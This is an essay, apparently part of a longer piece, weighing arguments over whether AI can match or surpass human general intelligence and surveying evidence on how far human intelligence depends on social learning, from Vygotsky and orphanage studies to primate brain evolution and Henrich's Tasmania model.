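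One bizarre error proves little about a machine. We could infer more from the same error in a person, because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who can't count the letters in a short word will probably struggle with a contract too, but a language model that miscounts them may analyse the contract perfectly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to successes, so a high IQ test score doesn't show that an AI is broadly capable. Errors still matter when they stop a system from achieving its goals. An AI bookkeeper that handles 99 invoices flawlessly but sends the hundredth payment to a stranger is a bad bookkeeper on either model.

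They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from brains, but this doesn't follow. A different design is a reason to expect the gaps between people and machines to vary from task to task, though the machine could still be ahead in every task. For example, an electronic calculator works nothing like a slide rule and is better at every calculation a slide rule can do.

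### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and denies that human intelligence is general. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, and in late 2025 he said that general intelligence doesn't exist. He said people think their intelligence is general because they notice only the problems they can think about.

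Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent. But he called the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. He found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

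LeCun replied with a calculation that a brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of possible tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals to the brain. If a task consists of answering yes or no to every signal, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. The brain has about 10^14 connections. If each stores 32 bits, the brain has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible settings. That is far fewer than the number of tasks, because 3.2 × 10^15 is far smaller than 2^1,000,000.

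The same calculation would rule out generality for anything that could exist. Almost all of these tasks have no rule shorter than a complete list of the answers, and no physical object could store that list. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. His view also gives no reason to think machines won't surpass people, since narrow human abilities would leave machines more room to do better.

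### If people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch starts from an idea much like Hassabis's and concludes that there can be no higher kind of mind than ours. A cheap laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything any mind could. If a machine had an idea that seemed beyond us, people could work through its program step by step, using paper or computers for extra memory. Machines could therefore differ from us only in speed and memory, and technology can give people more of both.

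This argument has a gap, because people can follow a procedure without understanding what it achieves, as a clerk can add up columns of figures without knowing what they measure. Deutsch expects that people could always invent the concepts they needed to understand the procedure. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about explanation that the mathematics of computers does not prove.

Even if he is right, an idea that humans could reach in principle might take too long for any person to reach in practice. A single modern AI chip can do about 10^15 simple operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to match one second of the chip's work. Most intellectual work also has a deadline. If two chess players understood the game equally well, but one had a minute for all her moves and the other had a week for each, the second would win nearly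 every game.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster, which would still fit half a century of work into a year.

Towell doubts that tools can make up for a small working memory. A notebook can store 500 quantities, but its owner can still think about only a few of them at once, so she may miss a pattern that depends on all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another at once, and even with databases and supercomputers, biologists failed to solve the problem for decades.

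Deutsch could call AlphaFold one more tool that extends human thought. But if every AI counts as a human tool, no AI can ever surpass people, which is why Genewein and colleagues set their 2010 limit. Greater speed and memory would be enough for AI to get more done than people. To keep up, people would have to add the same speed and memory to their own minds.

### Comparing minds without a scale

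In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander defends "intelligence" as an ordinary fuzzy concept, like strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, even though strength includes lifting, boxing and gripping and nobody has a formula for combining them. It is less clear whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger at lifting. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, though we may not be able to say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

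Such words are useful when the abilities they cover tend to go together. Alexander gives the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate about as closely, at 0.76.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* objects that intelligence tests contain only questions with checkable answers. Problems such as how to live a good life need a different ability, which the tests don't measure, so they would yield a single general factor whether or not the two abilities were related. If this is right, an AI could beat us at every question with a checkable answer and still be poor at other problems. Alexander's correlations don't rule this out, since they come from the tests.

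A fuzzy comparison also can't support claims about amounts. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* replies that this makes sense only on a scale with equal steps, and that nobody has justified such a scale. We can therefore say that a machine is more intelligent than a person, but not that it is twice as intelligent. Anyone who claims that intelligence is growing exponentially has to choose a particular measure and defend it.

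If a machine is better than a person at every task that matters, the comparison needs neither correlations nor a scale. Take three tasks with made-up scores out of 100:

| | Diagnosis | Teaching | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| First AI system | 95 | 40 | 90 |
| Second AI system | 96 | 75 | 92 |

If the tasks count equally, the first system averages 75 and the person 60. If teaching counts for 80% and the other tasks for 10% each, the person wins by 67 to 50.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain of this arbitrariness. But the second system is ahead in every column, so it wins under any weights that are non-negative and not all zero.

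A list of tasks doesn't need to include every possible one, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that no list does. If machines were better than us at science, medicine, law, business and teaching, it would be little comfort that people were still better at tasks nobody wanted done. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise accepts that intelligence isn't a simple quantity but says there are levels AI hasn't reached.

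AI may never outperform humans at every task. If it ends up far ahead on most tasks and behind on a few, whether it has surpassed us will depend on how much those few tasks matter. A hospital that needs X-rays read and a parent who needs a babysitter could reasonably give different answers.

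## The view that machines will not match human general intelligence

Some researchers think machines will never match people across a wide range of tasks. Some of their arguments are meant to apply to every possible computer, while others apply only to current methods and allow that better ones might succeed. An argument of either kind contains a mistake if it would also rule out something machines already do.

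### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof stated so exactly that a computer could apply them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to take any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and construct a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which G denies, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

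The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. Suppose a program could prove everything a certain mathematician can. The program amounts to a formal system, so there is a statement, G, that it cannot prove. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the program doesn't match her. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and it is his main reason for thinking that the brain uses physical processes no algorithm can imitate.

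Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960, to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician knows only that G is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that much too. To know that G is true, she has to know that the program is consistent. Since the program is supposed to match her own reasoning, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Even careful people can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from laws of logic that he took to be sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

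Penrose answers that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so we should consider what they would accept after reflection. But someone would still have to know that all those corrected beliefs are consistent. Programs can also make and correct mistakes. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

People also have blind spots much like G. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". It is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't make Lucas any less intelligent. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's result to language models, accepts that people have the same limit if their reasoning amounts to a finite formal system.

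The Gödel argument concerns one specially constructed statement for each program, so it doesn't rule out anything that machines already do, and it would matter little even if it worked. A computer that could never prove that statement might still be better than every person at medicine, law and nearly all of mathematics.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They think the only way to build such an AI is to copy the workings of the human brain in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. The brain is a complex system, and they say no mathematics can predict such systems well enough.

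In a complex system, averages leave out important details, and behavior can depend on events far in the past. For example, a man's remark at dinner may depend on a quarrel with his brother twenty years ago, which no study of average diners would reveal. Landgrebe and Smith add that a rough model is not good enough, because its errors grow exponentially.

The computer scientist William Rapaport reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that Landgrebe and Smith go from "no known mathematics can do this" to "no mathematics could". They say that solving the problem would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite eminent physicists who thought no such discovery would come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton could have said the same about calculus. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof comparable to Turing's proof that no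 program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Even the complex-systems experts they cite say that such systems can be understood.

Rapaport's more damaging objection is that a machine can match a mind's abilities without copying a brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps by which something works, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a schoolchild without going through the same steps. Human ability also covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within that range to match it.

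Predicting human behaviour is therefore the wrong test of whether a machine can match human intelligence. A program can give a patient good advice even if it is impossible to predict exactly what a particular doctor would say to her. Exponentially growing errors would ruin a forecast of one person's behaviour, but even a perfect copy of that person would soon behave differently from the original without being any less intelligent.

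The argument also rules out things that people have already built. Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics cannot fully capture steam engines or computers, yet, as Rapaport points out, engineers build both. They also say that no one could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to reply appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They sometimes reply badly, but people do too, so a standard of perfection would also rule out human intelligence.

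### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise argument for this view in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

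They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people did in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person.

The standard for success is very low. Suppose a situation has 1,000 possible responses, and people might give any of 10 of them. A program that picks at random will behave like a person 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by some margin, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. If a situation takes *n* bits to describe, the margin must be at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time either.

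The theorem is that her task is intractable. As situations get more complex, the time the task takes grows too fast for any computer to keep up, much like the time needed to try every combination of a growing set of switches.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each a string of bits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

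If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, she could feed it these examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat guessing, the first case would hold; otherwise, the second would. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so her method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the step of the proof where the examples are fed to the learning method. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast program could generate. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on these examples, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

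Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. The patterns known to be hard to learn include the output of programs that cryptographers designed to scramble data, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles that output.

If the method has to work on every such pattern, the proof is valid, but it shows only that no method can learn everything a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. As an argument about AI, it then has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem.

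Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out something machines already do. If we replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, the same steps lead to the conclusion that no machine can learn to label the photographs. Neural networks have labelled them well since 2012. The same steps would even rule out a machine learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

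The proof also doesn't depend on the learner being a machine, so it would apply equally to a child who learns how people behave by watching them. Children can learn this partly because their brains are already suited to the kinds of pattern they will meet. Machine-learning methods have built-in leanings too, called inductive biases. For example, the networks that learned to label ImageNet had a design well suited to images. Nobody knows whether some design would suit human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

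Van Rooij and colleagues answer people who find today's AI strikingly human by saying that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and they call such systems "decoys". They may be right that AI makes very unhuman mistakes, but this doesn't fix the flaw in their proof. Even a sound proof that machines cannot learn to behave like people would leave open whether machines can outperform them. For example, the best chess programs beat all human players, though they don't play like people.

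### The abstraction barrier

Arguments against present methods are narrower and harder to refute. Alexander Lerchner's abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. It grew out of his work on consciousness. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) starts from the fact that a computer is physically just a set of continuously varying voltages. Somebody has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and what the 0s and 1s stand for. Lerchner argues that only a being with experiences can divide the world into meaningful symbols.

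*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues mainly against the idea that machines could be conscious. Showing that there is a limit on what machines can discover requires a further argument. Genewein and colleagues provide one by pointing out that people extracted concepts such as force from long experience of the physical world, while language models get them ready-made from text. On this view, AI's rapid progress on tests comes from mastering what people already know and can check, and is little evidence about whether it can go further.

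A broad version of the hypothesis says that no computer can discover a new concept without help from a being that has experiences. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, provides evidence against this. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. On a much smaller scale, Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a simple program that inferred that its surroundings contained quantities it could not observe.

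So the broad version seems to rule out something machines already do. Lerchner could reply that people gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules, and that the hard part is finding concepts in raw sensory data. Either way, AlphaZero learned from its own games, so it is not a counterexample to the narrow version, which concerns only systems trained mainly on human writing.

The example of a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science suggests a way to test the narrow version. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites the researcher Tom Zahavy's argument that language models struggle with leaps like the one from Newton to general relativity. But relativity is too distant a goal for a model that starts before Newton, and Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, would be a fairer target. Earlier texts include Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies.

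Suppose the model proposed that a single force makes apples fall and keeps the Moon in orbit, worked out how the force weakens with distance, and correctly predicted something not in its texts, such as when a comet would return. That would refute the claim that such systems can only recombine existing concepts. Failure would be weaker evidence for the claim, particularly because far too little writing survives from before 1687 to train a model of today's size.

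Researchers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new concept. Robert Hooke had suggested to Newton that the Sun's attraction weakens with the square of the distance. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the model's success as a recombination of existing ideas, but the same objection would apply to Newton's own work.

Genewein and colleagues think that if the barrier is real, AI may have to form concepts directly from sensory data and test them by acting in the world. Progress would then depend partly on how fast experiments can run.

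### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has argued for years that AI should learn this way. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but not through language models. In late 2025 he left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. These systems learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what effects their own actions will have.

Part of his case is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumes that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries about one byte per second. The child has therefore received

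16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

through the eyes alone. This is roughly as much data as there is in all the text that developers use to train a large language model.

What a child sees changes very little from one moment to the next, which weakens the comparison. LeCun thinks this repetition helps because it gives a learner regularities to find. But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still grow up to be as intelligent as other people. They touch things, move around and use their other senses to learn what their actions do, so practice at acting may matter more than the quantity of data.

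LeCun also says that a language model produces its next word without working out the consequences. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee through a door can foresee a spill and slow down. LeCun wants machines to plan in the same way, by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best. He says they should predict a summary that keeps only what matters rather than every detail, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move.

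In 2025, while he was still at Meta, its researchers trained a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that world models can handle simple physical tasks, but it doesn't rule out that language models could learn to do them too.

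He also argues that errors build up. If a model has probability *e* of making an error at each token, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At one error per 1,000 tokens, a 5,000-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of containing no error.

This argument would rule out things that machines already do. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The formula wrongly treats every error as permanent, but a model can notice a mistake, test its work and go back. LeCun's points about text and planning don't depend on the formula.

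The term "language model" is also becoming less clear, because developers now train these systems on images and by trial and error, and connect them to tools. Genewein and colleagues think present methods may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add to them. If that happened, LeCun could attribute AGI to the additions.

To avoid a dispute about names, he would have to specify an ability that systems built around a language model will never acquire. It could be learning to drive quickly, one of his favourite examples. A teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more. If a system built around a language model learned as quickly as a teenager, that part of his case would fail. But AGI doesn't require every human ability, so a machine could reach it without ever learning to drive.

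## How far human intelligence depends on other people

The four-year-old in LeCun's argument learns by watching and trying things out, but real four-year-olds also spend much of the day with people who talk to them, answer their questions and show them how to do things. On the social view, this company is a large part of why children become intelligent, and a child with the same eyes and hands but nobody to talk to would develop very differently.

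### Thinking as conversation

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934, stated the best-known version of the developmental claim. He held that each of the higher mental abilities, such as reasoning and deliberate memory, appears first between the child and other people, and later inside the child. His simplest example is pointing. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and her mother sees this and fetches it. The baby was only trying to grasp the toy, but her mother treated the movement as a request. After enough episodes like this, the baby stretches out her hand to make her mother act.

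Vygotsky thought that speech develops in the same way. Adults guide a child with words, such as "put the big one at the bottom". Later the child says such things aloud to herself, and eventually silently. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had regarded young children's talk to themselves as immature speech that would die out. Vygotsky tested this by making tasks harder, for example by taking away a pencil that a child needed for a drawing. The share of such talk nearly doubled, and much of it was about how to solve the problem. Children talked to themselves much less when he placed them among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, which suggested to him that this talk grew out of talking to others. In his view, it becomes silent verbal thought rather than dying out.

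The American philosopher George Herbert Mead reached a similar position by thinking about gestures. In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), which an editor compiled mainly from students' notes after his death, he describes two dogs about to fight. Each dog reacts to the other's movements, but neither means anything by its own. A person who shouts "Fire!" hears the word as everyone else does and is inclined to react as they will, so she knows what she is telling them. Mead believed that thinking is a conversation of this kind with oneself.

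Children learn to take more points of view into account as they play. A child who plays shop is the shopkeeper one moment and the customer the next, while a child who plays baseball has to keep in mind what everyone else on the field will do. Mead called the attitude of the whole group the "generalised other". His account goes beyond the developmental claim towards the constitutive one, because he saw thought as a social act carried out in private.

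Both accounts fit deliberate, verbal thinking best, but some thinking seems to develop earlier. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen, and let them watch a hand add a second. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll, as though they had expected two. They can hardly have learned to expect that from conversation.

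Adults can also keep some abilities after losing most of their language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with brain damage who could no longer tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but could still do sums with brackets. The men had learned arithmetic from teachers before their injuries, so their cases don't contradict Vygotsky's account of how reasoning starts. They are harder to reconcile with Mead's view, unless the inner conversation does not need sentences.

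### Children who get too little care

The most commonly cited cases are children who grew up almost alone. Genie, a Californian girl, spent most of her first 13 years tied up in one room. After her rescue in 1970 she learned many words but little grammar. But her father had also beaten and underfed her, and had believed since her infancy that she was disabled, so nobody can know how she would have developed in a loving family. Another American girl, whom the sociologist Kingsley Davis called Isabelle, was shut away until the age of six and a half with a mother who could not speak. Within about two years of being discovered, Isabelle had caught up with other children. She might have recovered better than Genie because she had her mother's company, but many other differences between the two cases might also explain it.

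Studies of orphanages involve far more children. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, they generally found that the later a family adopted a child, the lower the child's IQ. But these studies have a related weakness, because none of them assigned children at random, and families may have chosen the healthiest and liveliest children first.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project was the first study to randomly assign children to foster care or an institution. Tens of thousands of abandoned children lived in institutions in Romania, and a government minister invited American researchers to test whether foster care was better. The researchers screened 187 children under 31 months old from all six of Bucharest's institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes. They then drew numbers from a hat to send half of the other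 136 to foster families and leave half where they were. The city had almost no foster care, so the project recruited and paid 56 families. The children who moved were 21 months old on average. The researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own parents.

The authorities could move any child out of an institution, and by the age of four and a half only 20 of the 68 children assigned by lot to institutional care were still there. The researchers counted every child as part of their original group, so the results probably understate how much foster care helped.

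| Average score | Foster care | Institution | Own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 85.7 | 77.1 | 103.4 |
| 54 months | 81.0 | 73.3 | 109.3 |
| 18 years | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 |

A score of about 100 is average for a child's age. The researchers used a different test at each age, so a lower score further down the table doesn't mean the children declined.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports the results at 18 for 95 of the original 136 children. Foster care still raised IQ by about nine points, almost 14 years after the project handed its foster families over to the local authorities, whereas gains from early programmes for disadvantaged children often fade.

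Observers had rated how well adults looked after each child in early childhood. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for about half of the effect on IQ, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver accounted for 71%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Height, weight and head size did not explain a statistically reliable share of the effect, which is some evidence against better food as the main cause, but Humphreys and colleagues can't rule out food, schools or neighbourhoods.

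Only the nine-point difference comes from random assignment. Children who had spent time in an institution scored about 26 points below those who never had, but the groups already differed at birth. Babies who ended up in institutions had weighed nearly 600 grams less on average, and little is known about their mothers' pregnancies. The nine-point difference may underestimate what family care contributes, because the foster children had already spent most of their first two years in institutions. Those who moved earlier tended to do better, though the researchers did not choose the age of the move at random.

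The children in the institutions had staff and one another for company, but they had too few adults, rigid routines and little to play with or listen to. The trial therefore compares poor company with good company. It is strong evidence that the quality of care affects how intelligent children become, but it doesn't show what would happen to children with no company at all.

### A language that children made

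Some deaf children have plenty of affection but no shared language. If their parents can hear and don't know a sign language, the children make up gestures, which linguists call homesign, to use at home. Most deaf people in Nicaragua were in this position before the 1970s, and they seldom met one another.

Then a school in the capital, Managua, began to bring deaf children together. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* says that it opened with 25 deaf students in 1974 and had more than 400 by 1983, while *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* puts the later figure at 251. According to *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil*, the teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish but let the children sign outside the classroom. On the school bus and in the playground, the children developed a language that no adult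 could have taught them, because no one knew it. They settled on a common vocabulary and then on regular ways of combining signs.

The way signers describe movement shows what the group added. To describe a ball rolling down a hill, English speakers use separate words for the manner of the movement (*roll*) and its path (*down*). According to *Simultaneous structures in sign languages*, deaf homesigners in Turkey described about half of such events with one gesture that showed both at once, and about another third by the path alone. They seldom used separate gestures for manner and path in sequence. In 2004 Ann Senghas and her colleagues found that Nicaraguans who had joined the signing community in its later years usually did use separate signs in sequence, while its founders did so less often. Separate signs are more useful because people can recombine them. Someone who has signs for *roll*,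 *climb*, *up* and *down* can describe four movements, including a ball rolling uphill.

A single homesigner does not produce a full language in a lifetime, but a few hundred children produced one in a couple of decades, and the youngest did much to make it systematic. However, these younger children signed with more structure than the signs they saw around them had. That extra structure must have come from something in each child's mind, so the community does not fully explain the language.

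Many homesigners who never join such a community still have families, friends and jobs. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who earned and spent money every day. They had an approximate sense of quantity but no exact way to count. When shown more than three objects, they usually held up close to the right number of fingers, but they could not reliably match the number exactly.

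Homesigners also have trouble understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. If a boy puts a toy in a box and his sister moves it while he is out, most five-year-olds know that he will look for it in the box. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that deaf adult homesigners had not gained this understanding from a lifetime of watching other people.

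Even some of the founders of Nicaraguan Sign Language found such tasks difficult. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these older signers did worse than younger ones, who had more signs for knowing and thinking. Over the next two years the older signers learned more of these signs and their performance improved. The groups were small, and someone who fails a laboratory task may still understand people well enough in daily life. But company alone was not enough for these adults, who had always had it. They lacked symbols for numbers and for thoughts, which hearing children pick up from other people without noticing.

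### What made the human brain large

Evolution could also have made people dependent on company if human brains grew large to deal with other humans. According to the social brain hypothesis, living in a group is mentally demanding because each animal has to keep track of who is related to or allied with whom, and who can be trusted. In 1992 the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 groups of related primate species. Those that lived in larger groups had a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain. The amount of fruit in their diet made no difference. Evans and colleagues rely on this work when they say that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, "not habitat difficulty".

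Later evidence does not support such a confident statement. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, studied more than 140 species and corrected for similarities between closely related ones. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size, and no measure of social life made a difference once diet was taken into account. In her account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests two reasons. Fruit grows in scattered places at certain times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought. It also supplies more energy, which a large brain needs. But the study measured whole-brain size, whereas Dunbar had studied the neocortex. DeCasien also says, in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017),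 that foraging, social life and cognition probably evolved together.

In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies treated evolution as instantaneous. A species that switched to eating leaves a million years ago may still have the brain of a fruit-eater. Their model of 128 species lets brains lag behind changes in diet or social life, and it finds that both affect brain size. The social effect comes from the mating system, such as whether animals live in pairs or in groups with several males and females. The number of animals in the group has a slight effect in the opposite direction. Leaf-eaters' brains seem to have shrunk, perhaps because a gut that can digest leaves uses energy that the brain would otherwise get.

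Sociality also contributes less to general ability than the hypothesis suggests. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Those from species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a non-social one. Among carnivores, bears are mostly solitary but have relatively large brains, as *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* points out.

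Comparisons like these show which traits go together but not which caused which. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead modelled how a woman's body divides its energy between brain, reproduction and everything else as she grows. A bigger brain can store more skills, which bring in more energy, but it also uses a lot of energy. She gets energy by meeting four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The researchers tried every mixture of the four to see which would lead to brains and bodies of human size. The closest match was 60% alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature and 10% pair against pair, with no contests between individuals.

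In the model, only the challenges of nature produce large brains that last. More cooperation leads to smaller brains, because each partner can rely on the other's skills and put less energy into her own, so these figures do not mean that cooperation accounts for 30% of the human brain. Competition can set off an arms race, but rivals then become so hard to beat that individuals do better to stop growing and have children early.

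They did so only if new skills kept bringing in much more energy even after a young person had learned many. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, which would leave a role for the social view. A girl who works out alone how to find roots will soon run out of discoveries, but one who learns from her community always has another technique to learn. As McElreath (2018) emphasises in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, the model doesn't include culture, so for now the suggestion is speculation. If it is correct, people needed large brains mainly to deal with nature, and those brains were worth having because people learned from one another.

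### Toddlers and apes

If humans evolved to learn from one another, small children should be especially good at it. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as someone moved it under cups, or judging which of two plates held more. Others were social, such as following someone's pointing finger to find something hidden.

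On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. In one social task, an experimenter showed the children and apes how to pop open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children copied her, while the apes tried to smash the tube or pull the contents out with their teeth.

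So toddlers seem to lack the general advantage over chimpanzees that a bigger brain might be expected to give. They are good at learning from people, and after years of being taught they far outdo any ape at physical tasks too. But the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that all the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children. The children had also lived in families for two and a half years, so the results don't separate what they inherited from what they had already learned.

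### Tasmania and the collective brain

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, calls a group of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". His best-known evidence comes from Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than the mainlanders and lacked some things their ancestors had made, such as bone tools. In 2004 Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost these skills because their population was too small.

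His model assumes that everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then someone gets lucky or has a good idea and does better. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and it is larger for harder skills. The term β measures how much the copies vary, *N* is the number of learners, and ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. With more learners, somebody is more likely to match or beat the original.

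*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* gives Henrich's estimates that the population was 5,000 before the losses and 2,000 after. If α is 9 and β is 1, average skill among 5,000 people changes by −9 + 0.577 + 8.517, a gain of about 0.09 per generation. Among 2,000 people, it changes by −9 + 0.577 + 7.601, a loss of about 0.82. The break-even point is about 4,550 people. For an easier skill, with an α of 5, 2,000 people are more than enough. A shrinking population would therefore lose its hardest techniques and keep its simple ones.

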